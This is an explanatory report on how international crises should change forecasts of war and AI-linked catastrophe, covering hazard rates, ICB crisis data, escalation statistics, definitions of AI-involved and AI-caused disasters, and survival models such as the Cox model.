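# How International Crises Should Change Forecasts of AI-Linked Catastrophes

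## What are base rates, hazards and crises?

Forecasters of rare disasters usually start by dividing the number of times a similar disaster has happened by the number of years on record, which gives an annual rate such as 1%. Suppose a forecaster has estimated 1% this way, and two great powers then enter a military confrontation in which warships shadow each other, ambassadors go home, and one government sets a deadline. The forecaster has to decide whether 1% is still right.

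A forecaster who keeps the 1% ignores the most important thing they have just learned, but one who replaces it with a gut feeling discards the only number based on a past record. Political scientists and statisticians have methods for adjusting such a number. They estimate how much more often fighting breaks out under some conditions than under others, and they check the estimates against cases they had set aside. These methods work best where there are many past cases, as with clashes between states. They work less well for nuclear war, which has no full-scale precedent, and worse still for catastrophes involving artificial intelligence, where there are almost no cases to count. All of these applications use the same few terms.

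### Rates, horizons and hazards

Frozen water pipes are a fair everyday stand-in for war, since bursts are rare and costly and bunch together in cold spells.

A *base rate* is how often an event has happened per year, or per case, in a chosen set of past cases. If 10 of a town's 1,000 houses have a burst pipe in an average year, the base rate is 1% per house per year.

The *reference class* is that chosen set, such as every house in the town or only the old ones with bare pipes in the loft. A house belongs to many such classes, each with its own rate, and no rule determines which is right. A narrow class resembles the case at hand more closely but contains fewer houses, so its rate is less reliable. The choice matters a great deal for war. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, cite research on long-running rivalries showing that roughly 5% of *dyads*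 (pairs of states) account for a disproportionate share of wars. A base rate counted over all dyads is therefore much too low for India and Pakistan and too high for Norway and Bolivia.

The *horizon* is the length of time a forecast covers. The chance of a burst tonight is far smaller than the chance of one this winter, so a probability means very little unless its horizon is stated.

A *conditional probability* is the chance of one thing given that another is true, such as the chance that a pipe bursts tonight given that it is minus 15 outside. Two forecasters can give very different probabilities for the same pipe and both be right if only one of them knows the temperature.

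The *hazard* is the rate at which an event occurs at a particular moment, if it has not already occurred. For the pipe, it is the rate at which a still-intact pipe bursts at three in the morning. Because a hazard is a rate, it has units such as "per year" and can be larger than 1. A hazard of 2 per year that lasts a week gives only about a 4% chance of the event, just as a car going 60 miles an hour for ten seconds covers only a sixth of a mile.

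A *hazard ratio* is the hazard under one condition divided by the hazard under another. If intact pipes burst thirty times as often per hour in hard frost as in mild weather, the hazard ratio of hard frost to mild weather is 30. A high ratio doesn't mean the hazard itself is high, because the hazard in mild weather may be so low that thirty times it is still low.

### From a hazard to a probability

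Call the hazard λ and the length of the period t, and suppose for now that λ stays constant. Cut the period into n short slices. The chance of the event in any one slice is about λt/n, so the chance of getting through all n slices unharmed is about (1 − λt/n) multiplied by itself n times. As the slices get shorter, that product approaches exp(−λt). The chance that the event happens at some point in the period is whatever remains:

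P = 1 − exp(−λt)

With a hazard of 0.01 per year, the formula gives a probability of 0.995% over one year, which is close enough to treat as 1%, and 9.5% over ten years. The ten-year figure is below 10% because it is the probability of at least one disaster, so a future with disasters in both year three and year seven counts only once.

Over a single month, the same hazard gives a probability of 0.08%. If the hazard were twenty times higher for that month, a ratio invented only to show the arithmetic, the probability would rise to 1.65%, more than in an entire ordinary year. The forecaster in the opening example therefore can't keep using 1%. They also have to choose the horizon first, because a confrontation can account for most of the risk over the next month but barely change a forecast for the next thirty years.

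The formula holds only for a constant hazard. If the hazard varies, the total hazard accumulated over the period replaces λt in the formula. A forecaster who uses the simple formula to turn an annual base rate into a hazard assumes that every week of the year is equally dangerous, which is plainly false for pipes and also false for states.

### What counts as a crisis

To calculate a hazard ratio for war, researchers need to define the dangerous condition, and the most widely used definition comes from the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) project. According to the project's *Project Info*, the political scientists Michael Brecher and Jonathan Wilkenfeld started it in 1975, when there was little systematic knowledge of how leaders perceive crises and make decisions in them, especially in weak states or outside Europe. *Version 16* of the dataset covers 512 international crises from 1918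 to 2021.

Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2007), in *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*, set three conditions for a foreign policy crisis. A state's highest-level decision-makers must perceive

- a threat to basic values,
- finite time in which to respond to it, and
- a high probability of involvement in military hostilities.

All three conditions are perceptions, so a government can be in crisis while its adversary is not. ICB researchers have identified 109 such one-sided crises between 1918 and 1994. Forecasters watching events live have to infer what leaders believe from speeches and troop movements, without the cabinet minutes that historians can read decades later.

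The wording of the third condition has also varied. Iakhnis and James (2019), in *Near crises in world politics*, quote it as a "heightened" probability of hostilities rather than a high one. This requires only that hostilities be more likely than usual, meaning a hazard ratio above 1, and sets no absolute level. The looser wording admits more cases and better fits the question of how far a crisis should move a forecast.

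An *international crisis* is made up of individual states' crises. It begins when the first state perceives all three conditions and ends when the last state no longer does. ICB counts the foreign policy crises of the United States, the Soviet Union and Cuba in 1962 as one case, the Cuban Missile Crisis.

Two rivals can arm against each other and trade insults for decades without being in a crisis, if they face no deadline and have no special reason to expect fighting soon. *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 2024) uses deterrence to distinguish this general tension from a crisis. *General deterrence* discourages a rival from starting a challenge at all. When a crisis erupts, general deterrence has already failed, and each side must persuade the other to back down from a challenge under way, which the paper calls *immediate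 deterrence*. The paper also identifies a steep rise in stress on decision-makers as a common feature of states in crisis.

Iakhnis and James use the term *near crisis* for the narrow category between tension and crisis, in which leaders perceive a threat and a deadline but no heightened chance of fighting. Their list includes the Soviet downing of an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960 and the shooting down of Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in September 1983. Newspapers treated both as crises, so a forecaster who multiplies the hazard of war whenever headlines are alarming will do so too often.

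Iakhnis and James define international wars as crises that escalate to extreme violence, measured by casualties. A crisis can also arise during a war, when the military balance turns against one side, and this is when a conventional war might turn nuclear.

A hazard ratio of crisis over calm should be read with caution for two reasons. First, ICB counts a case as a crisis only when leaders already think fighting has become more likely, so crises will contain more wars than calm periods if leaders' judgment is even slightly reliable. Second, as Beardsley and colleagues note, a state that starts or escalates a crisis has already taken its opponent's visible strength into account, so the pairs of states that end up in crises are not a random sample. Some of the extra hazard therefore comes from the kind of states involved and would exist without the crisis. This hardly matters for prediction,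 but it matters a great deal for estimating how much safer the world would be if diplomats defused the crisis.

### Which states are great powers

Scholars disagree about which states are great powers. In *Back to Bipolarity*, Lind (2024) measured the economic and military strength of the states that historians agree were great powers between 1820 and 1990, and used the results to work out the threshold for being one. The threshold is lower than people often assume. The Soviet Union competed with the United States for decades, though its GDP peaked at about 44% of America's. Still, only the United States and China pass the threshold today. Russia and India come close on economic size but fall far short on military spending, while Japan and Germany have large enough economies but seem unlikely to build the military forces to match.

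The Correlates of War Project's *State System Membership List Codebook* (2024) describes a broader alternative, a list of major powers that conflict researchers use in their statistics, with entry and exit dates for each state. *Correlates of War Analysis*, an online set of charts drawn from the project's data, shows nine states that have held the status at some point: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (America, Britain, China, France and Russia), plus Germany, Japan, Italy and Austria-Hungary.

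For forecasting catastrophe, the sensible present-day list of great powers is the United States, China and Russia. Russia fails Lind's spending test, but it holds one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, and leaving it out would exclude the most studied nuclear confrontations of the past seventy years. Kempkey and colleagues also treat these three as great powers in their examples. The longer list is still useful for studying the past, because these three states alone provide very few wars to count. But its extra cases bring back the reference class problem, since they include Austria-Hungary in 1914, which had neither nuclear weapons nor a telephone line to its enemies' leaders.

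### AI-caused and AI-involved catastrophes

An *AI-involved catastrophe* is a very large-scale disaster caused in part by an AI system's action, error or use. Official definitions are similar in form but set the scale differently. The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. An *AI disaster* is a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. (The paper also uses *AI hazard* to mean an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, including near misses. This is unrelated to the hazard rate λ.) California's law on advanced AI models sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident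 to which a model "materially" contributes (*California SB 53*, 2025, AGORA copy).

A disaster is *AI-involved* if an AI system contributed to it, and *AI-caused* if it would not have occurred without the AI system. The second definition is the "but-for" test lawyers use for factual cause. If an AI warning system mistakes a flock of birds for missiles and this leads to a launch, the disaster is AI-caused. If leaders have already decided on a strike and use AI to choose the targets, the disaster is AI-involved but not AI-caused, because the strike would have happened anyway. Every AI-caused catastrophe is also AI-involved.

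The test is hard to apply because a long chain of events has many but-for causes, including the radar, the duty officer and the general who shortened the checklist, and someone still has to choose which of them to call *the* cause. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments on how people make that choice. When an AI system was split into a language model and the agentic tool built around it, people judged the tool more causal, so how investigators divide a system can affect which part gets blamed. Insurers have a more practical rule for deciding which losses count as AI-mediated at all. In *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), the AI must have been a substantial contributing cause, not merely present in the workflow.

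Even with that rule, the AI-involved category grows simply because armed forces adopt AI. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) describes how AI lets one military process information and respond faster, its adversaries build similar systems to keep up, and commanders with less time may rely on AI recommendations instead of waiting for detailed analysis. Kempkey and colleagues report that AI capabilities tested on the battlefield are already spreading between states. Once armed forces use AI to sort intelligence and rank targets, it becomes hard to describe any large war without mentioning an AI system.

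Suppose the chance of a catastrophic great-power war stays at 1% a year. If AI would be a link in 10% of such wars today and 90% in a decade, the annual chance of an AI-involved catastrophe rises from 0.1% to 0.9%, even though the world is no more dangerous. A forecast of "radio-involved wars" made in 1920 would have shown a similar rise, because radio was a link in nearly every large battle of the Second World War.

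To learn whether AI makes a crisis more dangerous, a forecaster needs to subtract the catastrophes AI prevents from those it causes. The result could be negative. Kempkey and colleagues expect AI to add to escalation pressure on balance, but they allow that better early warning and crisis-management tools could offset part of it. Total risk might then fall even as AI's share of it keeps rising.

Existing estimates often address only one of these questions, depending on their wording. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports estimates from 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI, who disagreed strongly about the probability that AI will *cause* an existential catastrophe by 2100. These leave out a nuclear war in which AI merely helped with targeting. California's statute leaves out more, since it exempts lawful federal government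 activity, including the American military's lawful use of AI. A forecaster who used the statute's category for a great-power crisis would exclude much of what the crisis makes likely. The AI-involved category has one practical advantage over the causal one, because investigators can often establish afterward that a system took part, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

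## How often do international crises escalate, and what moves the odds?

About one in five crises in the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) dataset reached full-scale war. That rate changes a good deal depending on what counts as a case and what counts as escalation. There have been too few confrontations between nuclear-armed states to estimate a useful rate for them.

### What researchers count

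Version 16 of the International Crisis Behavior Project's data offers three possible denominators for escalation rates: 512 international crises, 1,131 *crisis actors* (states whose own leaders perceived a crisis) and 1,000 *crisis dyads*. Two states form a crisis dyad if at least one meets all three conditions for a crisis and at least one has directed a hostile action against the other. About five new international crises have begun each year since 1918, so a forecaster learns little from hearing only that one has begun somewhere.

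ICB researchers add new cases and revise earlier ones, so analyses of different releases cover 470, 471 or 475 crises. The escalation rates below come from releases whose data end in 2015 or earlier.

Iakhnis and James supplement the list of crises with 86 near crises from 1918 to 2015, including the Hainan Island incident of April 2001, when an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter. Two team members independently searched the news for each month, and the team discarded about half the candidates at that first stage. Iakhnis and James included only near crises that never grew into crises, so forecasters can't use the list to work out how often a near crisis becomes a crisis. They also expect to have missed mild cases, especially in the early decades and in Africa, because events that die down get little press coverage.

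*Militarized interstate disputes* are a third kind of case. A dispute is a threat, display or use of force that one state deliberately directs at another, regardless of how leaders on either side perceive it. A warning shot that a patrol boat fires on its government's orders can qualify even if neither side's leaders are worried. Conversely, a government that expects massive retaliation for a terrorist attack can be in crisis before any troops have moved. *Introducing ICBe* (Douglass, Scherer and colleagues, 2024) lists about 5,900 entries in the dispute data for 1816 to 2014, compared with about 1,000 for ICB. Conflicts that meet both definitions tend to be more severe than those that meet only one, so a rate of war per dispute and a rate of war per crisis aren't interchangeable.

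Douglass, Scherer and colleagues also built a much more detailed record, *ICBe*, from 471 histories that ICB researchers had written in a uniform style. Coders recorded up to three events per sentence, noting who was involved, whether the event was a thought, a statement or an action, and whether it was armed. Researchers can use the resulting set of about 32,000 events to study the order in which things happened during a crisis.

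None of the crisis records covers calm periods. They give the chance of war per crisis, but calculating the hazard ratio of crisis to calm also requires data on the wars and years outside crises.

### How many crises turn violent

Sweijs, Usanov and Rutten (2016), in *Back to the Brink*, report that 45% of the more than 450 crises since the First World War involved no violence. Of the 470 crises that Iakhnis and James analysed, 98 (21%) reached full-scale war, the highest level on ICB's four-level scale of violence. The table shows how the share of crises that escalate changes with the cases and outcome counted.

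| Cases | Number | Outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| International crises | over 450 | any violence | 55% |
| International crises | 470 | full-scale war | 21% |
| International crises and near crises | 556 | full-scale war | 18% |
| International crises outside long wars | 403 | full-scale war | 8% to 21% |
| Pairs of states in a crisis, 1918–2010 | 847 | serious clashes or war | 54% |

Adding the near crises lowers the share because, by definition, none of them can contain a full-scale war.

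The row for crises outside long wars is the closest match for a forecaster watching two states that are still at peace. The ICB data include crises that broke out during wars, and 67 of the 470 crises belonged to a long war. If all 67 are among the 98 crises that reached full-scale war, only 31 of the other 403 did, or 8%. The share can hardly exceed the 21% rate for all 470 crises, since crises in long wars reach full-scale war more often than others. A forecaster who needs an exact figure would do better to calculate it from the ICB data than to use 21%.

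Counting pairs of states raises the share of violent cases, because large crises contribute more pairs and are also the most likely to become wars. A crisis between two states contributes one pair, while a crisis with three states on each side can contribute nine. The 54% figure therefore gives extra weight to the worst cases. It also counts serious clashes that fall short of war.

Even the 21% average describes few crises well. In Iakhnis and James's statistical model, an otherwise typical crisis outside the Middle East had only a 3.9% chance of becoming a full-scale war. A minority of much more dangerous crises raises the average.

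### Crises between major powers and between nuclear powers

For major powers, the most recent careful comparison is by Vasquez and Owsiak (2025), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their book *Crises, War, and Diplomacy*. They examine 15 crises since 1815 with major states on opposing sides. Seven ended in war between major states:

- the Crimean War,
- the Italian war of 1859,
- the Franco-Prussian War,
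- the Russo-Japanese War,
- July 1914,
- Danzig in 1939, and
- Pearl Harbor.

Eight did not, including the Munich crisis of 1938, the Berlin crises and the Cuban Missile Crisis.

Vasquez and Owsiak chose their 15 cases to contrast crises that led to war with crises that didn't, so the share that led to war (seven, or 47%) shouldn't be used as an escalation rate. Comparing the cases may still show what separates the two groups.

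Their list also shows how much the escalation rate depends on the definition of escalation. They count a crisis as escalating only if major states fight each other, so they classify Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 and its later war against Ukraine as peaceful, because NATO's members did not send forces to fight. None of their seven wars began after 1941. Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea from late 1950, so whether there has been a great-power war since 1945 depends on whether China was already a great power then. A forecaster estimating a rate for the nuclear age therefore has either zero or one war to count.

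Crises between nuclear-armed states are rarer still. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) applies ICB's definition to them and works through four:

- the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962,
- the Kargil War of 1999 between India and Pakistan,
- the 2017 standoff between India and China at Doklam, and
- the tension between the United States and North Korea.

One of the four, Kargil, became a conventional war, and none became a nuclear war. A complete list would include other crises but would still be short, because only one state had nuclear weapons before 1949 and few pairs of nuclear-armed states have been serious rivals since.

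A short record of crises without nuclear war can rule out only very high risks. Suppose there have been 20 crises between nuclear powers, which is a generous count, and each had the same chance p of ending in nuclear war. The chance that none of them did is (1 − p)^20. If p were 5%, that chance would be 36%. It doesn't fall to 5%, the usual threshold for rejecting a hypothesis, until p reaches about 14%. Twenty crises without nuclear war would therefore be compatible with a risk of one in ten per crisis and with a risk of one in ten thousand. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would take about 300 crises without nuclear war.

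Even this calculation overstates the strength of the evidence, because it treats the crises as independent and equally dangerous, even though the leaders in later crises knew how close the earlier ones had come.

### What a forecaster knows on the first day

Several features that are visible as soon as a crisis begins shift the odds of war. *Odds* are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. Doubling the odds nearly doubles the probability of a rare event but raises the probability of a likely event by a much smaller proportion.

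In the model by Iakhnis and James, a violent trigger, such as a border attack instead of a verbal threat, multiplies the odds of full-scale war by about 2.5. For an otherwise typical crisis, that adds 5.5 percentage points to the probability of war. The odds are roughly twice as high for a crisis in the Middle East, where the probability is 8.1% instead of 3.9%. The probability is 23 points higher for a crisis within a long war than for one with no history of protracted conflict.

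The number of states involved in a crisis has one of the largest effects. The probability of war rises from 2.6% with one or two states to 17.5% with more than six. Forecasters should discount this effect because wars draw in other states, so some of the correlation must come from war increasing the number of states involved. Nobody knows on the first day of a crisis how many states it will eventually involve, either. Iakhnis and James offer the whole model as an illustration and did not test how well it holds up under other specifications.

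A comparison of crises with near crises suggests that different factors matter at different stages. The Middle East accounts for similar shares of near crises (17%) and crises (15%), yet crises there are twice as likely to become wars. Region seems to matter mostly after a confrontation has become serious. Violent triggers, which started 22% of near crises and 47% of crises, matter at both stages. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a factor that makes crises more common also makes them more likely to end in war.

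Hostility in the months before a crisis can also be seen on the first day, and crises that follow it escalate more often. The last row of the table covers 847 cases between 1918 and 2010, each a pair of states in a particular crisis. When either state had threatened, displayed or used force against the other in the preceding six months, 63% of cases led to serious clashes or war. The published totals imply a figure of about 45% for the other cases. Disputes that began in the final two weeks don't count as prior hostility, because they may be the start of the crisis itself.

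Part of that gap reflects the kinds of states involved. After controlling for a violent trigger, the gravity of the threat and the pair's earlier crises, a hostile run-up raises the odds of serious violence by about half instead of doubling them, which would raise a 45% chance to about 55%. In the fullest version of the analysis, the yes-or-no measure of hostility is no longer statistically significant, but the number of hostile days still is. Each extra hostile day raises the odds by about 0.7%, or about 23% over a month. Rivals' recent behavior is therefore useful evidence, but a violent trigger on the day is stronger evidence.

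There are two plausible reasons for the link. People who have endured months of shelling or raids may demand that their leaders settle the matter by force. Or a government that uses force in ordinary times may fear looking weak if it holds back during a crisis. The evidence somewhat favours the second reason, because states that had used force beforehand were more likely to escalate than states that had only suffered it. States that had both used and suffered force had the highest odds of escalating, about four times those of other states.

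### When states answer violence with violence

Once a crisis has begun, a forecaster can also watch the first moves. Beardsley and colleagues studied 300 crises from 1963 to 2019, dividing each into a *trigger* by the challenger, a *response* by the defender, and a *counter-response* by the challenger. They classed a move as violent if it involved military action against the adversary or its proxy, and as nonviolent otherwise, which gives eight possible sequences. They then tested 18 hypotheses about when one side's restraint or violence would lead the other to hold back.

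The results confirmed five of the 18 hypotheses. Defenders were more likely to answer a non-violent trigger without violence if the challenger had a large military budget or many allies. The proposed explanation is that restraint by a strong state doesn't look like weakness. In line with this pattern, when American officials accused North Korea in October 2002 of acquiring nuclear weapons technology, North Korea admitted it. The pattern has clear exceptions. In November 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian fighter that had briefly crossed into its airspace, despite Russia's strength.

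The other three confirmed hypotheses concern pressure on the state deciding how to respond. Challengers with good human rights records were more likely to respond to restraint with restraint. Challengers and defenders were also more likely to do so if they had an ally with many other alliances, perhaps because such an ally fears being dragged into a war and urges caution.

Beardsley and colleagues also expected restraint by a state with a great deal at stake to calm its opponent, but they found the opposite. The same analysis found, in a result they label speculative, that states were more likely to answer violence with violence when the attacker had little at stake, meaning that it faced neither grave damage nor a threat to its existence. In 36 of the 300 crises, the states involved perceived only a low threat, yet all three moves were violent. Examples include the fighting between India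 and Pakistan along their border in 2014 and the clashes between Afghanistan and Pakistan at Torkham in 2016. Beardsley and colleagues suggest that both sides can risk shooting back when neither expects total war.

If that is right, an exchange of fire near a disputed border is weaker evidence of a coming war than news coverage suggests, and the stakes matter more than the number of exchanges. Forecasters should treat this explanation as tentative because the researchers devised it after seeing a result they had not predicted. With 18 hypotheses, one confirmation could easily be luck, although five are harder to dismiss. The published results show how conditions change the likelihood of a peaceful reply, but not the overall probability that a state will shoot back. Forecasters can therefore use them to decide which way to adjust an estimate, but not how far.

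### Crises followed by more crisis

In *What Is Escalation?*, Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues (2024) treat a state as either in stability or in crisis at each step. They call an act escalatory if it raises the probability that crisis is followed by more crisis, and de-escalatory if it lowers that probability, so even a bombardment can be de-escalatory. This study and the one on the first three moves also appear as chapters in *A Century of International Crisis Behavior* (2026), a volume of research on the ICB data.

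Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues measured escalation using the events from 475 crisis histories. They supplemented the human coding with codes from a large language model, and kept only details recorded by two experts or by one expert and the model. They counted each sentence with at least one event as a step, which gave 7,126 steps, or an average of 15 per crisis. On average, then, a step had about a 93% chance of being followed by another.

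Since each crisis ends only once, the researchers predicted the number of steps remaining, which gives more information than whether the next step was the last. If every step has the same chance p of being followed by another, the expected number of further steps is p / (1 − p), or about 14 when p is 93.3%. An event that raised p to 95% would raise the expected number to 19.

The prediction came from a model made of many small decision trees. For each of 140 kinds of behaviour, the researchers gave the model the number of steps since that behaviour had last occurred. They divided the crises into ten groups and predicted each group with a model fitted only to other groups. They then calculated how much each behaviour added to or subtracted from the predicted length.

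Crises tend to last longer after ultimatums, mobilizations, weapons tests and broken-off negotiations, and to end after mediation, withdrawals and unconditional offers. Other results are counterintuitive. Of all the behaviours, a new military alliance is the strongest sign of a longer crisis, although it is a form of cooperation. Battles and attacks are weak signs of an earlier end, and surrenders and large territorial gains are stronger ones.

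Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues connect this to bargaining theories of war, in which states fight partly because they disagree about who would win. A new alliance adds to the uncertainty about who would win, and a decisive battle resolves it. Their results give less support to the older ideas that threats make an opponent back down or that each threat provokes a worse one until war breaks out. They more often saw states match each other's escalation and de-escalation.

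At the first step of the Cuban Missile Crisis, the model predicted about ten more steps. The prediction fell as the histories recorded withdrawals and mediation, rose when a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and dropped to four after a formal agreement and a further withdrawal.

The researchers stress that these are correlations. Mediators may arrive when a crisis is already winding down, and historians may leave mediation to the end of their accounts. Each step is a sentence rather than a fixed length of time, so one step might cover an afternoon and the next a month.

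A larger problem for forecasting war is that this measure tracks whether a crisis persists, regardless of how violent it is. A swift invasion that ends in surrender would count as de-escalation because the crisis is over, while a tense standoff that drags on without a shot would count as escalation. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply an annual risk of war by this measure.

A mobilization can help a forecaster estimate how long the risk of war will stay high. If it doubles the number of days a crisis is expected to last, it roughly doubles a small chance of war, even if the daily risk has not risen.

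## How do researchers estimate a hazard that changes over time?

Crisis records leave out calm years, so researchers who want a hazard ratio of crisis to calm follow pairs of states through peace as well as conflict. Each time a war begins, they compare the pair that fought with the pairs that didn't. The statistics come from medicine, where researchers study how long patients survive after a treatment. Here, a pair "survives" for as long as it stays at peace. *Event History Methods* (Box-Steffensmeier and Sokhey 2010) describes how political scientists also use these tools to study how long governments last and when political action committees donate money.

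### The Cox model

The statistician David Cox introduced the most popular of these models in 1972. It treats the hazard as the product of two parts:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

Here t is how long a pair has been at peace. The *baseline hazard* h₀(t) is the hazard when x is 0, and it can rise or fall over time in any pattern. The *covariate* x is a measured condition, such as 1 for a pair in crisis and 0 for any other pair. The *coefficient* β sets how strongly that condition shifts the hazard. With several covariates, such as a shared border and an alliance, the exponent becomes β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ….

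A calm pair has a hazard of h₀(t) and a pair in crisis has a hazard of h₀(t) × exp(β), so the hazard ratio of crisis to calm is exp(β). A β of 0 gives a ratio of 1, meaning no effect, and a β of 3 gives a ratio of about 20.

Researchers can estimate β without knowing the baseline hazard. Suppose that 100 pairs are at peace, one in crisis and 99 calm, and then one pair goes to war. If the hazard ratio is r, the chance that the pair in crisis is the one that goes to war is r/(r + 99), and the chance for each calm pair is 1/(r + 99). The baseline hazard multiplies every term in the numerator and denominator, so it cancels.

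Now suppose there are ten such wars, and the pair in crisis fights in two of them. Multiplying the ten chances together gives r²/(r + 99)¹⁰. The Cox estimate is the value of r that makes this product largest, which is about 25. This makes sense because pairs in crisis make up 1% of the pairs but account for 20% of the wars. The estimate would be 11 if the pair in crisis had fought in one of the ten wars, and 42 if it had fought in three. Adding thousands of calm pairs would barely improve the precision of the estimate, which depends mainly on the number of wars.

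A pair's crisis covariate x can change over time. It switches from 0 to 1 on the day a crisis begins and back to 0 when it ends, and at each outbreak of war the model uses every pair's value on that day. Giving a 1 to every pair that *ever* had a crisis would count decades of calm as crisis time and underestimate the ratio. Forecasters don't know future values of x, so they have to predict how long the crisis will last as well as how dangerous each day of it is.

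Almost all pairs of states reach the end of the data without having fought. Researchers call these pairs *censored* because they know that each stayed at peace for at least, say, 50 years, but not how much longer the peace will last. Suppose they watch 100 pairs for 50 years, and two of them go to war, one after 10 years and the other after 20. Counting all 100 pairs gives two wars in 4,930 pair-years, a hazard of about 0.04% a year. Counting only the two that fought gives two wars in 30 pair-years, or nearly 7% a year. The Cox model avoids this overestimate by keeping each censored pair in the comparison until its data run out.

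### Yearly data and years of peace

Most conflict datasets record only whether a pair fought in a given year. Until the late 1990s, researchers usually analysed them with a *logit* model, which turns covariates into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−βx))

This formula ignores the time since the last conflict, so two states that fought last year have the same probability of fighting as two similar states that last fought forty years ago. Beck, Katz and Tucker (1997), in *Beyond Ordinary Logit*, pointed out that yearly conflict data are survival data, with the start of each conflict rounded to the nearest year. They published the method in 1998 as *Taking Time Seriously*.

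The yearly version follows from the Cox model in two steps. If the covariates stay the same within a year, the hazard that a pair accumulates over the year is exp(βx) multiplied by the baseline hazard accumulated over that year. Call the logarithm of that accumulated baseline κₛ, where s is the number of years since the pair last fought. Putting the total into the formula P = 1 − exp(−λt) gives

P = 1 − exp(−exp(βx + κₛ))

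In practice, each κ is a yes-or-no variable for one length of peace, with one for the first year, one for the second, and so on. Beck and his co-authors recommend adding these variables to the logit, because the two formulas nearly agree when conflict is rare. An accumulated hazard of 0.01 gives a probability of 0.995% in the formula above and 0.990% in the logit. The gap is larger in very dangerous years. An accumulated hazard of 1 gives 63% in the formula above and 50% in the logit, so the choice of formula could matter for a pair that spends much of the year in a serious crisis.

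Leaving the length of peace out of a model causes two problems. Researchers become overconfident because they treat forty peaceful years between the same two neighbours as forty separate pieces of evidence. In simulations, this made the reported margin of error too small by half or more. They can also attribute an effect to a covariate that has none. Oneal and Russett found in 1997 that both democracy and trade reduced the chance of conflict. When Beck and colleagues reanalysed the same data with the length of peace included, the effect of democracy remained, but the effect of trade on the outbreak of conflict disappeared. A likely reason is that countries trade more after a long peace, and a long peace is a sign of low risk.

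The method does not account for conflicts before the data begin. If a pair of states has not yet fought in the sample, the time since their last conflict is counted from the start of the sample. In data beginning in 1950, two states that last fought in 1945 are treated the same as two that last fought in 1645.

Yearly data are also poorly suited to crises, which often last only weeks. If a crisis and a war fall in the same year, yearly data may not show which came first. Researchers can often date the start of fighting to the day, but they measure many covariates, such as trade and military spending, only once a year.

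### From peace to crisis to war

A *multistate model* follows a pair of countries through several conditions and estimates a separate hazard for each move between them. The simplest useful version has three conditions: peace, crisis and war. Let a be the hazard of moving from peace to crisis, w the hazard of moving from crisis to war, and d the hazard of moving from crisis back to peace. The chance that a crisis ends in war is then w/(w + d). If we leave out wars that begin without a crisis, a pair at peace faces a war hazard of roughly a × w/(w + d).

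An invented pair with a = 0.05, w = 0.5 and d = 5.5 per year has a crisis about once in twenty years. The average crisis lasts two months, and one in twelve ends in war. While the pair is at peace, its war hazard is about 0.4% a year. Once a crisis begins, the hazard jumps to 0.5 a year, about 120 times as high, but the chance that the crisis ends in war is only about 8%. A forecaster who quotes only the 120-fold jump or only the 8% chance will mislead people.

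The main advantage of a multistate model is that it lets a condition affect one transition between states without affecting another. A shared border, for example, might make crises much more common without making any given crisis more likely to become a war. A single-step model would combine the two effects into one estimate.

Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that researchers may become good at anticipating crises but will probably do little better than chance at predicting which ones become wars. His argument rests on the bargaining view of war, in which the weaker side makes concessions instead of fighting if everyone can see the imbalance of forces. Fighting can result only from things the two governments judge differently, which researchers can't measure from outside. The argument is persuasive but probably too strong, because a violent trigger is visible to everyone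 and makes full-scale war considerably more likely.

A pair of states can also have many conflicts, so researchers must decide when it is "at risk" of its next one. Box-Steffensmeier and Zorn (2002), in *Duration Models for Repeated Events*, compared the main approaches using 827 pairs of states from 1950 to 1985. One model treats a pair's fifth dispute the same as its first. Another, which they recommend for most political data, puts a pair at risk of a third dispute only after its second, and gives each successive dispute its own baseline hazard.

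How researchers defined being at risk changed the results a great deal, even with the same data and covariates. In the model that treats disputes alike, a one-point rise in a pair's democracy score went with a 36% lower hazard of a dispute, consistent with one of the best-known findings in the field. In the recommended model, which restarts the clock after each dispute, the same rise went with a hazard about 10% higher, a difference small enough to be chance.

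### Effects that fade or reverse

The basic Cox model assumes *proportional hazards*, meaning that a condition multiplies the hazard by the same number no matter how much time has passed. Box-Steffensmeier, Reiter and Zorn explain in *Temporal Dynamics and Heterogeneity in the Quantitative Study of International Conflict* why this is often implausible for states. Under the assumption, a shift in the balance of power has the same proportional effect in the first year of peace as in the fortieth. But if trade prevents war by giving businesses a stake in peace, the same volume of trade should reduce the hazard of war by a larger proportion after thirty years of peace than after three, because consulates open, firms build relationships and more industries come to depend on the other country over time.

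Researchers can let an effect change by adding a term that multiplies the covariate by time, usually by its logarithm:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx + γx log t)

The hazard ratio is now exp(β) × t^γ. If γ is zero, the ratio stays constant. If γ is negative, a harmful effect fades. Suppose t counts the weeks since a crisis began, the ratio is 20 after one week, and γ is −0.5. The ratio falls to 10 after four weeks, 5 after sixteen, and 1 after 400. After that it is below 1, which would mean the crisis lowers the hazard. That may only be a side effect of the formula, which is unreliable far beyond the lengths of time in the data.

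A real effect can also fade and reverse. Box-Steffensmeier and Zorn estimated the effect of democracy separately for each successive dispute between the same two states. A one-point higher democracy score was associated with a hazard about 35% lower for the first dispute and about 13% lower for the second and third, though the 13% difference is within the margin of error. For the fifth and later disputes, the hazard was about two and a half times as high. One explanation they offer is that democracies tend to win their wars, so some may learn that fighting benefits them. But the reversal is much less well supported than the fading, because only 17 disputes fall into that last group and the result narrowly misses even a generous test of statistical significance.

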